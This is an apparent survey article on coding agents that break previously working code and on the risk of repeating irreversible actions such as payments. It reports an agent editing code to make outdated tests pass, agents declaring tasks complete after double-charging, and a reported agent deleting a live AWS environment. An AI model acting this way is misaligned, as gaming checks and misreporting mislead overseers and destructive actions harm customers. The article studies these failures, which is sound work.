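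The agent then rewrote `@app.argument` and `@app.option` so that they only stored settings for `@app.command` to collect. It tested the stacked form, saw all 41 application tests pass, and submitted. The hidden test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed because a decorator used alone no longer registered anything. Those two tests kept failing through the end of the chain.

Cuadron and Gupta chose this case for clarity, not at random. The description of request 9 arguably invites the mistake, since it assigns registration to `@app.command`. Across all models, only 12 of 24 attempts at the request succeeded. But the agent had looked for the right information and dismissed it because the code was new.

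In the other example, Claude Fable 5 was working on lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language. Requests 2 and 3 had established that a named block starts with its name and a brace, with no colon between them. Request 4 asked only for a new function that writes lists. The agent added the function and ran the project's tests. Two old tests failed because they still expected the colon. The agent confirmed that they had failed before its change and noted that they were outside the request, but it then put the colon back "so all tests pass", which broke the hidden tests for requests 2 and 3.

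The other nine models did not change the colon and passed. The old tests were out of date because the benchmark hides the developers' updated versions, so this failure would be less likely in a well-maintained project. In this chain, the tests passed again after request 7.

### Why other benchmarks report different rates

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on a different kind of long task. Each of the 100 tasks starts from one point in a real project's history and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. The goal is to pass the later version's tests. In each round, an agent called the Architect reads the failing tests and the source code, then writes a document listing at most five urgent requirements. A second agent, the Programmer, implements them from that document. The tests then run again and the next round begins, for up to 20 rounds.

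The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which no passing test ever broke. It was below 0.25 for most of the models and above 0.5 for only two, both from the Claude Opus series.

Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent but smaller in later rounds. They suggest that models finish the easy requirements early, then attempt the hard ones by trial and error, with many local edits. The evidence for this trend is weak, since regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, and chance alone would produce about 10 of each. BOBA-Bench shows no steady trend either, with regressions involved in 38% of first failures in the first five requests, about 50% in the middle ten, and 38% in the last five.

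It is tempting to compare the 75% or more from SWE-CI with the 23% to 43% from BOBA-Bench, but the two figures measure different situations:

- The Architect sees which tests fail, so a break can become the next requirement. In BOBA-Bench the agent hears nothing.
- SWE-CI uses the tests of the final version from the first round, including tests for features that nobody has requested yet. BOBA-Bench protects the original tests and those of requests already made.
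- Every SWE-CI project has more than 500 stars on GitHub and at least three years of maintenance, while the median BOBA-Bench project has 46 stars. A larger test suite gives an agent more chances to break at least one test.
- SWE-CI dates from March 2026, before the release of most of the models in BOBA-Bench.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build a program from an empty folder in three to eight stages. One program is a code-search tool that handles only Python at first and later has to support five other languages. Each stage starts a new conversation, and the grader reruns the tests from all earlier stages. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed all the new tests in 55 of the 196 stages (28.1%), but it also passed all the earlier tests in only 29 (14.8%). In the other 26, the new feature worked but something from an earlier stage did not. Some of these failures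 may not be regressions, because the earlier tests may never have passed. No model got any of the 36 programs right from beginning to end.

Pan and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by running each request twice, once on the agent's earlier changes and once on the developers' code. The developers' code passes all the earlier tests, so if one fails afterwards, the agent's latest change must have broken it. They tested five agent systems on 100 sequences of three requests, using the models GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Starting from the developers' code, agents solved about 46% of the second and third requests, but they solved only 34% without breaking an earlier test. So roughly a quarter of the changes that solved a request broke something that an earlier request had established.

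In BOBA-Bench, only about 2% of the submissions that met their own request broke earlier work, roughly a tenth of the rate in the study by Pan and colleagues. That study's weaker models and shorter instructions probably explain part of the difference. Its median instruction has 24 words, which leaves an agent to guess much more. These factors may not fully explain a tenfold gap, and nobody has run the same agents on both benchmarks to find out.

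### Is agent-written code a worse foundation?

If agents write code that is hard to extend, later requests should fail more often even when the earlier work passed its tests. There is some evidence that the code gets worse. Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of a program's branching in already complex functions rose over the stages in 77% of attempts, and the share of duplicated or wasteful lines rose in 75.5%. Agent code scored 2.0 times as high as 473 open-source Python projects on the first measure and 2.3 times as high on the second. Agents told to write cleaner code started with better code, but it then declined just as fast.

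These measurements don't show that the untidy code caused the later failures. Testing that requires an agent to attempt the same request on two versions of the code, which Cuadron and Gupta did with eleven models. Each model attempted a request on its own implementation of the earlier requests and on the developers' implementation, both of which passed all the tests for those earlier requests. On average, models succeeded 1 percentage point less often on their own code. Across models, the difference ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, and was statistically clear for only three.

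Pan and colleagues found the same thing. When the agent's earlier changes passed all their tests, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

Agents fail a new request more often when the earlier work contains an undetected mistake. Cuadron and Gupta had five models continue after such a mistake and counted only failures of the new request's own tests. On average, these failures were 18 percentage points more common than after a verified request. For GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate rose from 4.3% to 28.5%.

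Difficult requests tend to follow one another, so the mistake explains only part of this rise. On the developers' code, GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% of the same requests, which leaves 15 points attributable to the mistake. The gap was 19 points for Kimi K3 and 9 for Claude Fable 5, although the interval for Fable 5 includes zero.

In the study by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the later requests began from agent code that already failed earlier tests. On these requests, agents solved the new request 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code, and they ended with every test passing in only 1.9% of cases. Over all 1,996 comparisons, agents building on their own code solved the new request 5.6 points less often than when they built on the developers' code, and the gap grew to 14.0 points if the earlier tests also had to pass.

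One of their examples shows how a mistake spreads. An agent working on unidiff, a library that parses patches, was asked to add a function that reads a patch from a string. It split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next request asked for the library's main class to accept strings as well. The agent found its earlier function and copied the faulty method. When it instead started from the developers' version of the code, it used their method and passed.

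Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* that agent code can be harder for a model to build on than human code, even when it passes its tests. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the functions each task targets, and had a model rewrite them. They kept the rewritten versions that passed the existing tests but did not already solve the task. The same model then attempted the task on both the developers' code and the rewritten code. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it solved fewer tasks on the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 points.

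The best predictors of these extra failures were small differences in how the code checks its input and handles errors. Many of the oversized repairs in the previous section added checks of this kind. Standard complexity measures mostly did not predict which tasks would go wrong.

The disagreement with the other two studies may be smaller than it looks. Patel and colleagues ran each combination once, used older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had only 16 tasks in their smallest comparison. On bug fixes the average gap was 4 points, close to the largest gaps that Cuadron and Gupta measured. Patel and colleagues also sent the agent straight back to the functions it rewrote, while later requests in the other studies often need different code. When agent-written code passes its tests, most of its disadvantage therefore seems to disappear, but small changes in untested behaviour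 can still cause trouble for whoever edits the same functions next.

### Can another model catch the mistake?

Because undetected mistakes do so much damage, a natural remedy is to have a model review each submission. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of their ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. They could write and run their own tests.

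Three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were strict. They rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations and still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong ones. The other seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. Across all reviews, the verdict was right 53% of the time. The strict models accepted 68% to 82% of their own mistakes but only 37% to 52% of other models' mistakes.

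Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, rejecting about 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. In the chains, about 86 of every 1,000 submissions contained a new failure. At those rates, Opus 5.5 would reject roughly 20 of those 86 and 71 of the other 914, so more than three quarters of its rejections would be of working code. It did better in the Django study described earlier.

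### What a bare warning achieves

A user who runs the program can often tell that something is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much that knowledge helps an agent repair its code. Whenever a request left one of the chain's hidden tests failing, the agent got one chance to fix the code before the next request. It worked in a new conversation that contained the request's description and a short message that verification had failed.

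This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained 1 to 22 points. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, up from 8% to 30% without the message. But the share of chains with a regression rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points. According to Cuadron and Gupta, this happens because the agent has to rediscover work it wrote in another conversation and breaks other things in the process. Each model ran the experiment once. The gain in completed chains was statistically clear for seven of the ten models, and the rise in regressions was clear for four.

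In a separate experiment that continued the same conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after the bare message and about 46% when the message also named the failing tests. With the bare message alone, they needed about three rounds to repair as many.

The message is only useful if it is usually right, so the researchers also tested false alarms. They told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that a randomly chosen 10% to 50% of their correct submissions had failed. In more than 4,400 such cases, the agents nearly always changed their code, but Sol broke it only 1.4% of the time and Astra 1.7%.

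That is far below the 6% to 44% per round for the small models that edited contest programs. Those models had no task description and no tests to run, while the agents here had both. An unnecessary edit therefore seems much less likely to break working code when the agent knows what the code is for and can test it.

Over 20 requests, though, rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points compared with a perfect checker, while rejecting half lowered it by 11 to 13 points and cancelled most of the gain from the true warnings. The unnecessary repairs also used about a third of all model calls. A strict model reviewer rejects about half of correct code and misses around half of the real mistakes, so it would be a poor substitute for someone who runs the program.

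### A company that doubled its output

In the benchmarks, nobody looks at the code between requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where people do. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

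The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change fell slightly, and it did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. If agents regularly broke earlier work in ways that people noticed, reverts should have become more common. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

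He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is somewhat reassuring. But counting reverts can miss defects, because a developer who finds one broken behaviour in an otherwise useful change will usually fix it and keep the rest. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records from the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code.

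The share of pull requests with at least one human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Most of the benchmark regressions would be hard to spot in pull request records like these anyway. For example, when cleo's lone decorators stopped working, the new feature worked and every visible test for it passed. At a company, that fault would most likely show up weeks later as another bug fix, with nothing linking it to the change that caused it.

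## Do tests stop agents from breaking working code?

In the cleo example, the agent had no test that would have exposed the regression. In other cases the project has such a test, but the agent doesn't run it, because large projects have thousands of tests and the agent has to guess which ones its edit could affect. Alonso and colleagues built a tool, TDAD, that predicts this in advance and gives the agent its predictions as a text file.

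### A map from code to tests

TDAD reads every Python file in a project and records its functions, classes and imports, and which functions call which. It then links each test to the code it exercises, mostly by file name, so `test_parser.py` goes with `parser.py`. When a name fits several files, TDAD uses the folder structure to choose.

For a given change, TDAD scores each test by the kind of link it has to the changed code and by how far that kind of link can be trusted:

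score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

TDAD ranks tests by score and keeps at most 50. A test with a direct link to the changed code has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, so it scores 0.965. A test that reaches the changed code through one to three function calls has a weight of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.56, so it scores 0.658. A test that only imports the changed file scores 0.485.

The agent gets two files without any of this arithmetic. `test_map.txt` lists the test files for each source file, and a 20-line instruction file tells the agent to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

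Alonso and colleagues tested the map on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which they compressed to run on consumer hardware. The agent attempted each task separately with the default prompt, with instructions to write tests before the fix, and with those instructions plus the map.

| | Default prompt | "Write tests first" | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
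| Old tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Regression rate per test | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |

The map cut the regression rate per test by 70%, but the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the two astropy tasks that caused most of the default agent's failures. With the map, the agent broke only 12 tests on one of them and submitted nothing on the other. Without these two tasks, the regression rate is 1.81% with the default prompt and 1.74% with the map.

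A patch that fails every test probably leaves a file that Python can't load, and running almost any test would reveal that. The map may therefore have helped mainly by getting the agent to run a test at all.

Alonso and colleagues give two reasons why the instruction to write tests first made things worse. The long instructions left less room for the project's code in a context window of only 32,000 tokens. They also encouraged the agent to attempt larger fixes across more files, without identifying which existing tests were at risk.

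Both reasons are plausible, but the increase depends on very few patches. Three Django patches failed all their tests, 603 in total, and the default agent had submitted nothing on two of those tasks. Without the three tasks, the regression rate would have been 2.6% with the instruction and 6.3% with the default prompt.

A second experiment used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in a different harness on 25 tasks. The map raised the number of solved tasks from 6 to 8, but with or without it, no patch broke an old test. The evidence that the map reduces regressions therefore comes only from one small model on 100 Python tasks. The researchers ran no significance tests, and they note that stronger models may respond differently to the instructions.

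Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, tried similar instructions on stronger models, but counted solved tasks rather than broken tests. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. The number of solved tasks fell by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. GPT-5.2, which had rarely written test files, now did so on nearly every task. It solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

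Telling capable models to write tests therefore seems to do little, but every model told to preserve the original code made smaller edits.

### Why a passing suite is weak evidence

When an agent reports that all tests pass, it usually means all the tests it chose to run. The average task in SWE-bench Verified involves a project with 11,769 tests. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that a full run took about 24 minutes on average across that benchmark and a smaller one, so an agent that reran everything after each change would spend most of its time waiting. In BOBA-Bench, submissions that followed a passing test run failed almost as often as other submissions.

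The tests that agents write often check very little. An assertion stops the test with an error if a result is wrong, while a print statement only displays the result, so the agent must read it correctly to notice a mistake. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four print statements for every assertion. The other four models that wrote enough test files to compare also wrote more print statements than assertions.

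An agent's test can also repeat the misunderstanding behind its patch. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks that condition may fix and test only the ordinary case, so the test passes and the bug remains. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it still misunderstands the issue.

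Agents also rarely test what should stay the same. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 tasks, each to write tests for an existing project. The tests had to pass on the working code, fail when the code under test was replaced with a stub that does nothing, and cover the cases on a checklist written by experts. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 44% of the tasks.

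One task involved the function that applies rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document-management program. GPT-5.4 tested it with two messages that had already been seen, so the function had nothing to do. The test checked that the function returned 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that both messages were still in the mailbox. When the researchers replaced the whole body of the function with `return 0`, all three checks still passed. The experts' tests used cases with visible effects, such as a rule that deletes two of the three messages in a mailbox.

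The leading models' tests often had this fault, covering many cases but with weak assertions. A test like GPT-5.4's does more harm in a project that agents keep changing, because it stays in the suite and passes whatever later agents do to the function.

### Training agents to write useful tests

Tao and colleagues reduced the problem of shared misunderstandings by giving the test and the patch to separate agents. The test agent sees the issue and the original code but never the patch. Its test must fail on the original code before the harness freezes it. The repair agent can't edit the test. If its patch fails, it sees the test output and can revise the patch up to five times. The harness submits the patch as soon as the test passes.

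Both agents run Qwen3.5-35B. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. A test is valid if it fails on the original code and passes on the developers' fix.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Solved, untrained repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first patch only) | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
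| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Hidden fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The first row shows the share of tasks solved before any feedback. With tests from the untrained model, that share fell by 3.9 points, so bad tests led the repair agent to break about 20 more correct patches than it fixed incorrect ones, out of 500. The loss would probably have been larger if the agent had not been able to submit patches that the test rejected.

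The test agent first learned from 5,000 example runs by a stronger model, which raised its share of valid tests to 39.6%. It then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a test received no reward unless it failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. To receive the full reward, the test also had to accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one in a small collection.

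Separate tests also helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of tasks it solved rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that one focused test covers too little of a Pro task, which typically has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for a Verified task.

These tests check whether the agent has fixed the bug but do little to protect the rest of the code. A regression test has to pass on the original code, and the harness rejects any test that does, so an agent using this method still needs the project's existing tests to find out what it has broken.

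### What maintainers find in patches that pass

The old tests miss things too, as a maintainer review that METR published in March 2026 indicates. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, as if they were real proposals. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR reports every model's result relative to that figure. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points higher on SWE-bench's tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

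Maintainers who rejected a patch gave one main reason, either that it did not fix the issue, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor. METR charts these reasons for each model but does not give the number of patches rejected for breaking other code. Any such patch would contain a regression that SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests missed, because the patches in the main analysis had already passed those tests. The chart may understate the problem, since the maintainers could not use the projects' automatic tests and had to find breakage by reading the code.

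The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets to revise a rejected patch, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar gap on 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour. Each of eight models would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks if only the tests had counted. When a model judge also checked whether the agent had finished the reorganisation and removed the old code, none passed more than 39%.

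### Using tests step by step

Tests are still the best protection an agent has. A sensible order is for the agent to record which tests pass before any edit, select the ones the change could affect, run them after each change, and return to the last passing version if one fails. The evidence for selecting and rerunning the affected tests is better than the evidence for recording the initial results or returning to an earlier version.

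An agent should record which tests pass before it edits the code, because otherwise it can't tell a test it broke from one that was already failing. Making the record later is risky because the agent has to remove its patch first. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a run on pytest in which the agent copied its changed files, restored the originals and started the tests. The command crashed before any test ran, and the agent had to restore its patch from the copies. The paper is about gaps in agents' reports and does not measure whether an early record prevents regressions.

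A record of which tests failed before a change is not enough by itself to stop an agent from breaking working code. In the lkml example from BOBA-Bench, the agent confirmed that two tests had failed before its change, then changed the code to make them pass and broke other tests.

TestPrune, a tool by Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, selects the tests most likely to be affected by an issue. It uses a model to predict which functions the issue concerns and which ten test files are most relevant. It then runs those files, records which lines each test executes, and repeatedly picks the test that covers the most lines not yet covered. This leaves about 9 tests, which take 52 seconds to run.

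When told to run a selected set of tests before editing and again after writing a patch, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and Trae Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 8.0% to 9.4% more tasks, or about 54 or 55 for every 50 they had solved before. In one Django task, all the selected tests passed before the edit, but one failed afterwards because the patch mishandled an empty directory. The agent corrected the patch and solved the task, which it had previously failed.

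The gain may not come entirely from fewer regressions, since the agents could also use the selected tests as models for new ones. On average, the selected tests covered only 71% as many lines of the buggy functions as the full set of relevant tests did.

The most direct evidence for running tests after each change comes from *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose agents make existing code faster. The faster code has to behave as before, so an incorrect patch is usually a regression. After each submitted patch, the harness reran the tests that the change affected and returned any failures to the agent, for up to five rounds.

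Adding the tests to a loop that reported only running times raised GPT-5.1's share of correct patches from 91.2% to 96.1% on GSO (102 tasks) and from 80% to 93% on SWE-fficiency-Lite (100 tasks). The smaller GSO gain is more convincing because GSO grades with hidden tests. SWE-fficiency-Lite grades with the project's existing tests, some of which the agent had probably seen fail and then fixed its code to pass.

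On GSO, the extra caution lowered the share of patches that matched an expert's speed from 33.3% to 24.5%. Agents wrote patches that were both correct and fast more often when they also received a summary of where the program spent its time.

Deng and colleagues tested after each submission rather than after each edit. Testing every edit would find a break sooner but would raise false alarms whenever the agent was halfway through a change. A failing test's output shows what broke, unlike the bare "verification failed" message in BOBA-Bench.

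Returning to the last passing version is easy to justify, but little measured evidence supports it. Kim and colleagues recovered five lost fixes this way, but only by using the reference patch. The last-pass rule that Yang and colleagues tested made almost no difference for Qwen3.6-27B, and its gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was measured on a small sample.

Several systems can return to an earlier version of the code. PerfAgent submits the fastest correct patch it has seen, which in one NumPy task was the fourth of five patches. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes an agent that goes back to its last working revision when a round of changes and its retry both fail. However, a revision counts as working if it compiles, and most regressions would pass that check.

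Choosing which version to return to can be harder than restoring it. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved copies of the whole machine while Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on five command-line tasks. When a run failed, a new agent continued from a promising copy. This succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts, while starting over with the same budget succeeded in 17. The harness ranked the copies by weak signs of progress, such as file edits and test activity, and an agent that inherited a plausible but wrong solution often kept editing around it. The new agent also had to work out what the previous one had been doing.

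A saved patch restores only the files it covers. Graviet and Shah built another task that stored part of the progress in a database outside the project's version control. Agents that started from the saved code changes failed all five attempts, while agents that started from a copy of the whole machine succeeded in four. Even restoring the whole machine can't undo a payment that another company has already processed.

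## Why is redoing an action riskier than redoing a draft?

Restoring a machine doesn't undo a payment, because the bank holds the record. *Revisable by Design* (2026) splits an agent's state on this basis into its context and the outside world. The context is everything the agent has read and written so far, and because it is data, the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point. The harness can only partly roll back changes to the outside world, depending on which actions made them.

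Redoing a draft is low-risk because each version replaces the one before, and only the last one counts. An agent can write nine wrong versions of a fix and still deliver a correct patch. Redoing an action is riskier because each attempt adds to the effects of the earlier ones. An agent that sends nine wrong emails and then a correct one has sent ten emails, and restoring a saved copy of its work won't unsend any of them.

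### A customer billed twice

In an invented example, an agent bills a customer $400 for work done in March, using a service that charges the customer's card and emails an invoice. The agent then reviews its work and sees that the invoice says "February". It creates a new bill with the right month, finds no mistakes in it and reports that the task is complete.

| Step | If the bill is a file in a folder | If the service charges the card |
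|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the bill | One bill, wrong month | $400 charged, one wrong invoice |
| It writes the bill again | One bill, right month | $800 charged, two invoices |
| It reviews the newest bill | Correct | Correct, but the customer has paid twice |

The agent was right that the invoice's text contained a mistake, and its new invoice was correct, but it also charged the customer again. It should have corrected the existing invoice or sent the customer a short note, and left the payment alone. No software failed, so no error message warned the agent.

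### What makes a repeat dangerous

Some operations are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to the ticket is not. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an engineering post by the payment company Stripe, recommends building services from idempotent operations, because a program that sees an error can then keep retrying until it succeeds. An idempotent operation, such as deleting a customer's account, can still do great harm the first time.

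The risk also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. By this standard, a message sent to outsiders is irreversible even if the sender can delete it.

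When an agent can't exactly undo an action, it may still be able to compensate by taking another action that offsets the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. But compensation can fall short. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid for a flight and has no trip. *Always-On Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that payments and sent messages are in systems the agent doesn't control.

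An agent that can check whether an action has taken effect has less reason to repeat it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services to test this. For some of these services, the table shows what happens when an agent makes the same call twice and how soon the result of the first call appears in the service's records.

| Action | Effect of a second call | When the agent can see the first |
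|---|---|---|
| Refund a charge | None | Immediately |
| Insert or update a database row | None | Immediately |
| Charge a card | A second charge, unless the agent reuses an idempotency key | Immediately |
| Start a deployment | A second deployment | Immediately |
| Send an email | A second email | After two minutes |
| Post on one of the social networks | A second post | Never |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent sends with a write so that the service carries it out at most once.

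An action also becomes harder to take back once other people respond to it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier did. The only protection is to control who sees an action before it is final.

### Why a refund does not erase a double charge

A refund is a second transaction with its own costs and risks. Stripe does not return the processing fee on the original charge, according to its *Refund and cancel payments*. If that fee were 3%, the extra $400 charge in the example would cost the business $12 even after a full refund. The customer sees the money about 5 to 10 business days later, and in the meantime another of their payments may fail for lack of funds.

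A refund can also fail, for instance because the customer has closed the account. The bank may take up to 30 days to return the money to Stripe, and the business then has to find another way to pay the customer. With bank debits, the customer may receive two credits for one payment if the business issues a refund while the customer disputes the charge through their bank.

Correcting a charge quickly comes much closer to undoing it. If the business refunds a card charge soon enough, the refund may go through as a reversal, which removes the original charge from the customer's statement and leaves Stripe with no fee. Cancelling a payment before it completes costs nothing. But somebody has to notice the duplicate in time, and in Li's tests the agents that had duplicated an action usually reported the task as completed.

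For these reasons Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. A grader that checked only the final balance would miss the duplicate.

### Code sits between a draft and an action

Version control systems such as Git save successive versions of a project, called commits. While an agent works alone in its own copy, the code is much like a draft, because anyone can return to an earlier commit. Returning becomes harder once other people build on the agent's version.

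Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of undoing an agent's changes after someone else had made further changes:

- **A text file.** An agent edited one paragraph and a colleague then edited another. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's edit and the colleague's. A three-way merge, which compares the original with the later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file alone for a person to sort out.
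- **A Git project.** An agent made a commit and a contributor made another on top of it. A command that steps back by one commit then removed the contributor's commit from the history and kept the agent's.
- **A database.** An agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table deleted the row too.

After the table was gone, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A check comparing the restored state with the original would have reported a perfect recovery, even though somebody's data was missing. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weak points, so the cases don't show how often such losses occur.

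Coding agents also take actions that version control does not cover:

- **Deployments.** A team can put the old version of a program back, but people have already used the faulty one, and any data it wrote is still there.
- **Database migrations.** A migration changes how a database organises its data. If it deletes a column, reversing it brings back an empty column, and the contents can come only from a backup.
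- **Published packages.** Once other projects have downloaded a faulty release, withdrawing it doesn't remove their copies.
- **Messages.** An agent can delete an announcement, but the people who read it still know what it said.

A single script can mix these actions with ordinary edits. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write code to operate shopping and other applications. One block might put an item in a cart, save an address and place an order. If the order fails, the item and the address remain. The agent sees only an error and often rewrites and reruns the whole block, which is the normal way to fix a script. The second run adds the item again.

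### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had deleted a working environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh's summary of the Financial Times report for Reuters.

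In a published reply, Amazon confirmed a disruption but attributed it to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said the same error could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. It called the newspaper's claim of another AI-related AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

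The two accounts are mostly about different things. The Financial Times' sources described what the agent chose to do, while Amazon explained why it could. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro deleted the environment.

If Kiro did, the choice would have been reasonable on a developer's test system, where deleting everything and starting again is often the quickest way to a clean state. On a live system, customers have no service until the rebuild is finished, even if the new system turns out to be as good as the old one.

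### One timeout, several possible outcomes

In the billing example, the agent knew that its first charge had gone through, but often an agent can't know this. Suppose it sends the charge and gets a timeout, meaning that no answer arrived within the time allowed. The agent sees the same message whether the request was lost on the way, the service charged the card but its reply was lost, or the request is still waiting in a queue.

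An agent unsure about a draft can open the file, but an agent unsure whether a charge went through has to act on a guess. Trofimov and Novikov describe the risks of each guess. If the agent sends the charge again, the customer may pay twice. If it assumes the charge succeeded, the customer may never pay. If it issues a refund, it may return money it never took. Waiting avoids these mistakes but leaves the task unfinished.

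Databases designed to work together face the same uncertainty after a crash, but they run a recovery procedure that determines what happened. An independent service has no such procedure with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown unless the service offers a way to find out, such as a status query.

### Why checking first is not enough

A careful agent checks the list of charges and retries only if the charge is missing. This works if the request was lost, or if the charge went through and appears on the list. It fails if the request is still in progress. The times in the timeline below are invented except for the last, which is the delay Li used in one test.

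| Time | What the agent does and sees | Charges if the request was lost | Charges if the request was late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends a $400 charge | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | Gets a timeout | 0 | 0 |
| 35 s | Lists the charges and finds none | 0 | 0 |
| 40 s | Sends the charge again, which succeeds | 1 | 1 |
| 90 s | Nothing | 1 | 2 |

The agent checked properly, and the list was accurate. At 35 seconds there was no charge in either case.

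Li proves that more careful checking can't solve this when a write is not idempotent and accepts no key. The result covers any policy that acts only on what the agent can observe. Suppose the policy always completes the task within some time *T* after the timeout if the original request was lost. It can do so only by sending the request again, so it has to resend by time *T*.

Now suppose the original request is only delayed and takes effect after time *T*. (Li adds a margin for lists that update late.) Up to *T*, every message and check is the same as if the request had been lost, so the policy sends it again. The original then takes effect as well, and the customer pays twice. More checks before *T* would not prevent this, because the original has not yet taken effect.

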